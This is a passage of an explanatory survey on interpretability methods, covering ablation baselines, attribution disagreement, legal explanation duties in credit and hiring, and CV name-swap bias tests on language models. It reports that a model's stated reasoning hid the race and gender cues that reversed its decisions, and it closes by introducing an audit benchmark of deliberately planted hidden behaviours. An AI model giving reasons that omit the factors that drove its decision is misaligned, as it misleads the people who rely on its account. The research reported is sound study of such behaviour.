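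The result also depends on the type of ablation. Zhang and McMillan set channels to zero because replacing them with averages could add evidence for a class, which sometimes pushed the ratio above 1. They did not try activation patching. On a vision transformer, they masked image patches instead of channels. The unconstrained map had a ratio of 0.45 and two ordinary attribution methods had 0.46 and 0.47, so this test did not distinguish the map from them. The black-image test still distinguished the unconstrained map from value matching, as the map obtained 99.5% of the requested classes and value matching obtained 0.1%.

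### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Even a map that passes these tests doesn't show which features of the highlighted region the model uses. If it highlights a bird's head, the model may be using the colour of the head, the shape of the eye or the texture of the feathers. These features occupy the same pixels, so the map adds their scores together.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate them by following one channel at a time. Their method extends LRP, which passes credit from unit j back to its input i by the rule

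Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the input's activity, wᵢⱼ the weight between them, zⱼ the sum of all such products for unit j, and Rⱼ the credit that j received. Concept relevance propagation applies the same rule but sets the credit of all other channels in a chosen layer to zero. Suppose a pixel on the bird's head receives 2 units of credit through a channel for red spots and 3 through a channel for black eyes. An ordinary map shows 5. The new method produces two maps, with 2 on one and 3 on the other.

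To find out what a channel represents, the researchers look for what is common to the image regions where it contributed most to a prediction. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map mostly marked the head. The separate maps divided the evidence into a red spot, black eyes and several dotted textures on the body and wings, and a dotted texture contributed most. People name the channels after looking at examples, so the names are interpretations rather than measurements.

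Strong activity in a channel also doesn't show whether the channel supports the network's answer. In one network, several channels responded to the buttons on both laptops and remote controls. For a remote control, channels for round buttons counted in favour of the answer and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed. A plot of where these channels were active would look much the same whether they supported the answer or opposed it.

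Achtibat and colleagues also applied the method to a picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The ordinary map highlighted the watermarked band, and the channels behind that highlighting responded to white strokes in written characters. They then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and the model could still recognise the safe, although the watermark had helped the prediction. Someone who saw only the map might have concluded that the watermark decided the answer. One of the channels also helped to detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the shortcut could damage correct predictions on other images.

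In a user study, researchers trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it. Participants saw explanations of images with the border and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
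| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients performed close to chance, yet they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. They also rated its maps among the clearest and those of concept relevance propagation as the least clear. Perceived clarity is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. The participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that they would have found the border on their own.

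### Labelling all the channels

Looking through examples for every channel in a large network would take too long. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use CLIP to automate this step. For each channel, they collect about 30 image patches that activate it strongly, embed them with CLIP and average the embeddings. An auditor can then type "watermark" and find the channels whose averages are closest to the embedding of that word. Relevance scores from concept relevance propagation show how much each channel contributed to a given prediction.

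In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the channels relevant to the class "ox" included ones for horns and fur, but also ones for carts, palm trees and Indian people, because the training pictures often showed oxen at work. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether these associations affected the output by generating pictures of the background features without an ox. The model's "ox" score easily separated pictures with just one of the features from pictures of real oxen (AUROC above 0.98). For pictures with all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers more than half the time. The features therefore mattered mainly in combination, which could not have been learned from the channels' labels alone.

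Their medical example shows how much a list of labelled channels can miss. They examined a VGG16 trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. Channels for red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and a channel for rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. They labelled 40 of the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer as responding to such artefacts and removed them. Accuracy for melanoma on clean images rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, which might suggest that removing the channels had worked.

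They then added the artefacts to clean test images. The model was only slightly less sensitive to them, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. The remaining channels evidently carried enough of the same information, so the 40 labels did not cover every channel through which the artefacts affected the answer. Retraining worked much better. For this, they removed the contaminated training images that the labelled channels had helped them find, and pasted artefacts at random onto others so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

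## A fly-vision model: matching the question before comparing the answers

In the image classifiers, the effect of removing a channel depended on what replaced it. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in flyvis, a network modelled on the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Flyvis has few enough connections to remove each one in turn, so Dhawan could measure every true effect and compare the gradient-based scores against them.

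The wiring of flyvis comes from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which in a real fly. The network has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million contacts between them, but all the contacts from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength. The network has 604 of these strengths. Below, "connection" means all the contacts that share one strength. Lappalainen and colleagues built flyvis and trained 50 copies of it to estimate how the parts of a scene are moving.

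The scores in this study are for connections inside the network, not pixels in the movies, so the study does not directly compare input attribution with mechanistic analysis. It isolates one cause of disagreement that affects both methods: the score is built for one baseline, but the experiment uses another.

### What replaces a removed connection

The target quantity M is the strength of the motion that the network reports in a chosen direction. Dhawan used two test movies. One shows moving stripes, and M is the motion reported in the true direction. In the other, the light and dark stripes swap at every step, which makes the network report motion the wrong way, and M is the strength of this reversed motion. The effect of connection j is

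effectⱼ = (M − M without j) / M

"Without j" is incomplete until someone decides what current the receiving neurons get instead. The main comparisons used three replacements.

| Replacement | What the connection carries instead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What if this connection did not exist? |
| Held-out average | Its average current over six other movies, with motion in other directions | What does its activity on this movie add to its usual level? |
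| Other stimulus | Its current, frame by frame, from the other test movie | What if this connection alone responded to the other movie? |

Cutting connections can rank their importance differently from replacing their currents with averages. Suppose each unit of current adds one unit to the output. Connection A carries a current of 10 on the test movie and 9 on average elsewhere, while connection B carries 4 on the test movie and 0 on average elsewhere. Cutting A lowers the output by 10 and cutting B lowers it by 4, so A appears more important, but replacing each current with its average lowers the output by only 1 for A and by 4 for B, which reverses the ranking. The effect can also change sign. If a connection carries 6 on the test movie and 8 on average elsewhere, cutting it lowers the output by 6, while replacing its current with the average raises the output by 2.

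The measured effects in flyvis also depended on the replacement. On average, only 6.6 of the 20 connections with the largest effects were the same under all three replacements for normal motion, and only 5.3 for reversed motion. Dhawan ran every intervention three times and got the same top 20 each time, so measurement noise doesn't explain the differences.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that replacing a component's activation can harm a model's output both by deleting the information it carried and by inserting false information. They call the second effect spoofing, and it may occur when later layers respond to a zero as if it were a signal. On GPT-2's name-completion task, they compared zero and mean ablation with a reference method that substitutes activations from three-name prompts. The effects of zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.590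 with the reference effects, and those of mean ablation had 0.825. They also searched for the constant that did the least damage when substituted for each component. For the median component, this constant did 11% of the damage that zero did. Neither constant contains any information about the prompt, so most of the damage from zero came from spoofing.

A replacement can also supply too much information. When Dhawan used each connection's average current on the test movie itself as the replacement, a search for small circuits succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But 13 of those circuits had no path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the information about the movie must have come in through the replacement currents. This baseline also made gradient methods seem to tend to miss inhibitory connections, but that pattern disappeared when the scores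 and the experiment both used the held-out average.

### Gradient scores against the measured effects

Attribution patching can match any of the replacements. In flyvis, the formula amounts to

scoreⱼ = sum over neurons and time of (cⱼ − rⱼ) × ∂M/∂x

where cⱼ is the connection's current, rⱼ the replacement current and x the total input to the receiving neuron. Setting rⱼ to zero gives the score for cutting the connection. Dhawan computed such scores, and the equivalent for integrated gradients, in ten of the trained networks. The table gives their average rank correlations with the measured effects, for normal motion and then for reversed motion.

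| Score built for | Effects measured with | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 / 0.886 | 0.777 / 0.614 |
| Zero | Held-out average | 0.190 / 0.062 | 0.122 / 0.007 |
| Held-out average | Held-out average | 0.884 / 0.860 | 0.565 / 0.385 |
| Zero | Other stimulus | 0.279 / −0.033 | 0.218 / −0.061 |
| Other stimulus | Other stimulus | 0.813 / 0.762 | 0.638 / 0.118 |

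Averaged over the two kinds of motion, attribution patching built for the held-out average reached 0.872 against the effects of that replacement. Built for zero, it reached 0.126 against the same effects. The scores built for zero predict the effects of cutting a connection very well, as the first row shows, but someone who saw only the 0.126 would probably conclude that attribution patching doesn't work in this network.

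The mismatched scores still separated the 20 most important connections from the rest almost as well as the matched scores did, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.970. This is a lenient measure because it ignores the order of the other 584 connections. The matched scores put only about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20, and the mismatched scores put about 10 there. A mismatch therefore does fairly little harm when a researcher wants a shortlist of connections to test, but it makes the scores unusable for estimating the size of the effects.

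Integrated gradients sometimes did poorly even after matching. For reversed motion and the other-stimulus replacement, its correlation was only 0.118. Dhawan points out that the reversed motion is very weak in several networks (about 2% of the normal output or less in six of the ten), so effects expressed as a share of it are unreliable. This can't be the main reason for the low correlation, because dividing all the effects in a network by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged, and attribution patching reached 0.762 on the same effects.

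The path is a more likely cause. The baselines matched, but integrated gradients scaled all 604 connections together, so it averaged slopes from networks in which every connection was weakened. By contrast, each measured effect came from replacing one connection in an otherwise intact network. In GPT-2's name task, integrated gradients found better circuits than attribution patching, so the flyvis result is no reason to prefer the simpler method everywhere.

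### Fifty trained copies

The attribution scores cover ten networks, but Dhawan ran some of the circuit experiments on all 50, and the results often differed between networks. One experiment silenced the output of T4 and T5, the cell types that detect motion in real flies. The reported motion then matched the original on at most two of eight test clips in 40 networks, but still matched on six clips in two networks.

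Another experiment was a search for a small set of cell types that could preserve the direction preferences of T4 and T5 with everything else silenced. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 networks. Every successful set included Mi1, but many of the other cell types varied. The known anatomical motion pathway was enough in only four networks. These differences had no apparent link to the networks' accuracy.

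The silencing result is hard to interpret because T4 and T5 account for eight of the 34 cell types that the network's final stage reads directly, so removing them may damage the readout as well as the circuit. The search avoids this problem because it measured the responses of T4 and T5 themselves. Its result means two sound explanations of flyvis can differ simply because they describe different trained copies.

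### The same mismatch in scores for inputs

The score for a connection is input times gradient with a baseline, so the same mismatch can affect scores for pixels, words or table columns. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zero to an average could flip the sign of most features for the same model and input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests replacements in a model that detects floods in radar images, warns that a constant baseline can hide important regions, as a black baseline does with a black crow. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a dark baseline is a poor choice for a flood detector. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacement value also strongly affects how attribution methods rank on insertion and deletion tests of their scores.

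Practitioners mostly encounter this as a disagreement between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods give different explanations of the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought raw values from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

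The researchers then measured agreement among six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On a table of criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The formulas predict this because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure a slope, while the other two multiply slopes by the distance from a baseline. Much of the disagreement here seems to come from comparing answers to two different questions.

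Not all of the results have such a simple explanation. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

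Even closely related methods can support opposite conclusions. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three classifiers on chest X-rays and measured how much the attribution maps from before and after fine-tuning overlapped. They used two relatives of GradCAM on the same 2,430 correctly classified images. InceptionV3's maps overlapped more than DenseNet201's with LayerCAM (0.777 versus 0.699) but less with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 versus 0.690). The two methods weight the gradients differently, and each result is correct for its own maps, so a claim that a model's explanations are stable has to specify the attribution method.

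### Checks before calling it a conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for when two attribution methods disagree. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then that they use the same baseline and definition of absence, and then how large each method's approximation error is. The disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. Sarpong and Commey also argue that dependence on a baseline is correct behaviour, and is a fault only when someone doesn't state the baseline or presents the scores as the only valid ones.

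A conflict between input attribution and mechanistic analysis needs a few more checks, because the two estimate different things. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each family of methods estimates. Attribution estimates sensitivity or a contribution relative to a baseline, a probe estimates whether a property is readable, and activation patching estimates the effect of one particular replacement. None of these is "the reason for the answer", though people often report them that way.

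Joshi and colleagues had language models rate 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, and the wording of about half could imply more than the method supported. This estimate is rough because the raters agreed only moderately, and it falls from 54% to 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. Their classification is also a little unfair to input attribution. They treat all of it as evidence of association, but SHAP and LIME rerun the model on changed inputs, and the paper's own table lists changing the input as an intervention.

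Together with the flyvis results, these accounts suggest the following order of checks.

1. Use the same target quantity and the same trained weights. In the sentiment study, the scores explained a probe while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, so the two sides had different targets.
2. Use the same unit. A word's score covers every route from that word to the output, while ablating an attention head closes some of those routes and may close routes from other words too.
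3. Use the same baseline. The easiest way is to choose one reference input for both sides. The attribution method uses it as the baseline, and the patching experiment takes its replacement activations from a run on it.
4. Use the same set of inputs. A score for one sentence can neither confirm nor refute an average effect over a thousand.
5. Test each explanation separately. For attribution, this means increasing the number of steps or samples until the scores settle, then running the random-weights check. For a circuit, it means comparing the result with both null models, random circuits and a randomised network.
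6. Find an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, write down both predictions, and run it. Ablating a single component is often a poor choice, because self-repair can hide its effect.

The unit and the baseline are the hardest to match, because an ablation involves more choices than people usually report. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six: the level of detail, whether to change a component or a connection, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the change destroys or restores the behaviour, and whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

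They also explain that an average is not fully neutral, because it removes only what varies across the dataset. A component that does the same thing for every prompt therefore appears to do nothing. Also, usually no input produces the average activation, which is a reason to prefer a reference input when comparing the two kinds of explanation.

Researchers who try several baselines should compare the results directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a result in Pythia-410M that was statistically significant when the baseline was activations from other prompts but not when it was zeros. The difference between the two results was not significant (p = 0.22), so there was no good evidence that the choice of baseline affected the result.

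Matching the experiment to the attribution score is sometimes a mistake. An engineer who plans to delete a connection needs to know the effect of deleting it, even if a held-out average would agree better with some score. In that case, the engineer should change the score to fit the experiment.

### A small conflict, worked through

Take a network with two inputs and two internal units:

p = ReLU(x₁)

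q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

F = p + q

At the input (4, 6), p is 4, q is 2 and the output is 6. An analyst computes integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) and gets 0 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. A colleague replaces p, which reads only x₁, with 9, its average over a set of other inputs. The output rises from 6 to 11, so the colleague records an effect of 6 − 11 = −5. The analyst reports that x₁ made no difference, while the colleague reports that it lowered the output by 5.

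Both explanations target F, but their units differ because x₁ also feeds q. If x₁ changes to 9, p becomes 9, q falls to 0, and the output rises from 6 to 9, so the effect of x₁ is −3. The colleague's result of −5 was correct for p but left out q. Replacing q alone with 0 lowers the output from 6 to 4, an effect of 2, and −5 + 2 = −3.

The baselines differ too. When the baseline is x₁ = 0, p is 0 and q is 6, so the output stays at 6 and the effect is 0, as the analyst found. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of −3 when the baseline is (9, 6).

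| Comparison | Integrated gradients for x₁ | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 0 | −5 |
| Same unit, different baselines | 0 | −3 |
| Same unit, x₁ = 0 as reference | 0 | 0 |
| Same unit, x₁ = 9 as reference | −3 | −3 |

Approximation could have caused a further difference. As x₁ falls from 9 to 4, the slope for x₁ is 1 until x₁ reaches 6 and 0 after that. A sum over two points gives −2.5, while a sum over twenty gives the exact −3.

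The set of inputs limits what either person can claim. "x₁ makes no difference" is true of the first example but not of the whole network, because at (8, 6) integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes the entire output of 8 to x₁ and none to x₂. Both numbers also pass a simple sanity check. If the weight from x₁ to q were 0 instead of −1, the output would be x₁ + x₂, and the analyst's score for x₁ would be 4. If the output ignored p, replacing p would have no effect.

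The numbers now agree, but the two people may still disagree about what the network computes. From the scores of 0 and 6, the analyst might infer that it outputs x₂. From the activations, the colleague might infer that it adds x₁ to x₂ − 4, since q is 2 when x₂ is 6. Both rules give the right output at (4, 6), and both predict 7 if x₂ is raised to 7, so that test can't distinguish them. If x₁ is raised to 8 while x₂ stays at 6, the analyst's rule predicts 6 and the colleague's predicts 10. Both are wrong, because the network returns the larger input, which is 8.

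## Loan and hiring decisions: explanations owed to people and regulators

Researchers can choose which question an explanation should answer. When the law requires a bank to explain why it refused a loan, or an employer to explain why it rejected a candidate, it also partly determines which question the explanation must answer. The most relevant legal provisions are the US duty to give reasons for refusing credit, the right to information in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the right to an explanation in the EU AI Act. None of them requires an account of a model's internal components.

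### Reasons for refused credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

The 2026 changes to the regulation did not alter this duty. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version, in effect since 21 July, removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, regardless of the lender's intent. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes.

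Input attribution fits this duty well, but the choice of baseline can change the reasons. Regulation B's official commentary accepts several ways of choosing reasons, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. People who just passed average 40 and 45, while all applicants average 25 and 42. Income is the larger shortfall in the first comparison (20 points against 15), and payment history is the larger in the second (12 against 5). Two lenders using the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

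Baseline Shapley values extend such comparisons to models without a table of points. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, found that the two methods agree exactly on additive models, where each feature contributes separately. They recommend baseline Shapley because integrated gradients needs a smooth function, and the outputs of decision-tree models, which are common for tabular data, jump from one value to another.

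### Two European rights

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rely solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

The court set out what people can ask for in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The assessment company then gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good, and said it had weighted certain data about her equally.

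The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must show the person which of their data the system used, so that they can contest the decision. The court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

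Input attribution can help show which data the system used, provided the method assigns no importance to data the model ignores. It is less useful for showing what would have changed the result. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a permanent job and two years at the same address, and an applicant has neither. With an approved applicant as the baseline, Shapley values attribute half of the refusal to each missing condition, but meeting just one of them would change nothing. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that such scores can also mislead about the effect of small changes. The lender can test directly what would have changed the result by altering the applicant's data and rerunning the model.

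Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many hiring and credit-scoring systems. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that neither of these concerns how the system processed its input. A bank could comply by describing when the loan officer saw the score, how much it counted, and why the application failed. Attribution could help explain why the application failed if the officer simply followed the score, but it doesn't show what the officer did.

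The practical force of Article 86 in late 2026 is uncertain. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* stresses that no postponement covers it. However, the AI Omnibus amendments adopted that summer postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules and most of the duties on companies that make and use high-risk systems will apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by then, unless the design changes significantly or the system is for public authorities. A company could therefore argue that the right covers few systems, if any, before that date, and still does not cover its older systems afterwards.

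The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates, but Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still before the European Parliament in August.

A faithful explanation also does not justify a decision, since an accurate list of attribution scores can show that the lender refused someone for an unlawful reason. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that explanation methods fall short of what the law needs, which is closer to a rationale with supporting evidence. This is a fair objection to treating a list of scores as compliance.

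### Two answers for a correlated feature

The reasons a lender gives must be factors it used, so it matters how an attribution method treats features that vary together. For example, a model might output an applicant's income, x₁, scaled so that the average is 0, and ignore a postcode score, x₂, that happens to equal x₁ for every applicant. One applicant has a value of 1 for both.

Shapley values require an expected output for each set of known features, and there are two common ways to calculate it. The interventional version keeps the known features fixed and draws the missing ones from the whole population, which breaks any link between them. The conditional version draws the missing features only from people who share the known values:

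v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

| Known features | Interventional expected output | Conditional expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, income adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and postcode adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. These are the same values as for OR, although the model contains no OR.

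The interventional values show which features the model uses. A test inside the model would give the same result, because replacing the postcode's signal would not change the output. The conditional values show what each feature reveals about the decision. The postcode predicts the output perfectly on its own, but so does income, so the two share the credit. The postcode's value of 0.5 therefore does not mean that it is half as informative as it could be. A refusal letter that named the postcode as a reason would be false, because the model does not use it.

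Some researchers have proposed using conditional values to detect bias. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that these values can give credit to a sensitive feature that a lender has left out of its model, as they did to the unused columns in the diabetes example. Such credit is a reason to look for a proxy, but it doesn't prove that the model discriminates. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

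They also tested which version of the Shapley value was more useful to loan applicants. They trained a linear model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by each version in turn, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the predicted log odds change when the feature moves from its average to the applicant's value. The scores for the linear sentiment probe follow the same formula. The test confirms that these values describe the model, but it doesn't show that an applicant could follow them as advice, since some features are hard to change and others change together.

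Conditional values did better than interventional values on a question about the world rather than the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that used only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use.

Interventional values also have a weakness. Calculating them in the loan example requires running the model on people with a high postcode score and a low income, and no such people exist. This is harmless in a linear model, but a more complicated model may behave arbitrarily on combinations absent from its training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over this. Some researchers recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while others reject it for risk management.

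Conditional values also depend on whether probabilities or log odds are averaged, which is a less visible choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the results differ. If the known features leave log odds of 0 and 4 equally likely, averaging the log odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting the result to log odds gives about 1.05. For adverse action reasons, the paper instead sets missing features to the values of a reference applicant who passed.

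When features are correlated, retraining a model can also change the reasons a lender gives. A model that read only the postcode, or one that averaged the two features, would give every real applicant the same output as the income model. The interventional values would be 0 for income and 1 for postcode in the postcode model, and 0.5 for each in the averaging model, while the conditional values would be 0.5 for each in all three models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that a provider who relies on SHAP rankings from a single model fails the AI Act's transparency requirement when features are correlated, though it presents this as its own interpretation of the law. That seems too strong, because the three models read different features and their interventional values should therefore differ. The instability is a problem mainly if the lender presents the ranking as a stable fact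 about the applicant.

### Changing the name on a CV

When an employer uses a language model to screen candidates, names, pronouns and other details in a CV can reveal race and gender even if the employer removes the fields that state them. To test how models use this information, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed only the names and pronouns in 111 real CVs from IT workers, so that the same CV appeared to come from a Black or White candidate, or from a man or a woman. The model then decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results below are averages across the four.

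In a simple version of the task, the four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added realistic context, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

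Meta's description included language about diversity, but removing those passages left gaps of similar size in the commercial models, so that language doesn't seem to explain the direction of the gap. Asking these models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company that tested its system with one prompt could easily miss a gap that appears with another.

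The models' stated reasons did not reveal the gap. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision for 63 CVs, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender in any of these cases. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that 20 years of experience and an engineering degree outweighed a background in government work. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, citing that background as one of the reasons. Some of the 63 reversals could be chance if the model's answers vary from run to run, but chance would not consistently favour one group.

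A recruiter who read only the second answer would have found nothing wrong with it, because its reasons are relevant to the job and true of the CV. But they omit a factor that affected the decision. Asking a model to explain itself is therefore not a reliable way to find the factors it used.

### Removing the difference inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gap by editing the open models' internal activity. They used a separate set of invented scenarios, calculated the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, and rescaled it to get a direction u. During screening, they moved each activation h to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

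h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, b is 2, and an activation with a value of 2.7 is moved to 2. They made this edit for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and left none above 2.5. The replacement value mattered here too. In early tests, setting the value along the direction to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

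The edit also worked when the CV gave no name. The researchers added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The unedited models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and editing them with directions calculated from the invented scenarios removed most of this difference. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and that the inference affected their decisions. The evidence is not conclusive, because the edit might have made the models less sensitive to colleges in general. Repeating the test with random directions would help rule that out.

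As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate for candidates from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise of 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient as well as less biased. If two equally large groups end up with the same rate, somewhere between their original rates, the average moves by at most half the original gap. The largest gap in any single test was 15 points, so correcting it could have moved the average by at most 7.5 points.

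Changing the names showed that the models treated otherwise identical CVs differently. This test required no access to the models' internals, and the researchers also used it to check whether their internal edit had worked. The edit showed that much of the difference in treatment passed through particular directions inside the models. It provided a remedy that also applied to a cue the researchers had not used to find those directions.

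Internal analysis did not reliably predict the gap. Karvonen and Marks used attribution patching to score SAE features for their effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more high-scoring features related to race or gender tended to develop larger gaps later. But the researchers had only a few models and many ways to analyse them, and could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

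### Evidence for different claims about discrimination

Claims that sound alike can require quite different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing the applicant's name would change the decision | An input test with everything else in the application kept the same |
| The model infers race from other details and uses it | An intervention on the internal representation, then input tests with new cues |
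| The lender or employer rejects one group more often | Statistics on actual decisions |

An input test is the most direct evidence of unequal treatment, but it covers only the cue it changes. A model that passes a test that changes names may still respond to colleges, addresses or gaps in employment. Input attribution can suggest which of these to test first, but a score near zero does not rule out a feature, since another feature may carry the same information. Research cited by Feng and colleagues has shown that the party under audit can manipulate attribution reports, so an auditor should not rely on them alone.

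Internal evidence is most useful when no one can list all the cues in advance. A model may encode race without using it, so removing a direction for race and seeing the gap close is much stronger evidence that it uses race than merely finding the direction. Even then, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as the skin-cancer classifier did after researchers removed 40 of its channels. So a claim that an edit removed discrimination still needs input tests in the setting where the employer will use the model.

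Neither kind of test shows how a system affects groups overall. Suppose the lender that uses only income approves 60 of 100 applicants from one neighbourhood and 30 of 100 from another. Changing an applicant's postcode would alter no decision, and no internal component would respond to it, but the approval rates would still differ by 30 percentage points. Equal rates can also mislead, because an employer whose model favours women for one job and men for another could accept both sexes at the same overall rate.

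The legal weight of such statistics depends on the jurisdiction and the type of decision. Regulation B no longer provides for claims based on unequal results alone, but KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on such claims have not changed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is also unclear whether courts will accept the new reading of the federal credit law.

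Collecting the statistics also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. In the EU, the AI Omnibus now permits companies to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for any AI system when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the provision does not require companies to check for bias.

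## Release decisions: audits for hidden behaviour and safety cases

An auditor who checks a hiring model for discrimination knows which details of a CV to change, but one who checks a general language model before its release often doesn't know what the fault would be, or whether there is one. To find out which tools help, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in language models and used another model to search for them.

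### Planted behaviours and the tools for finding them

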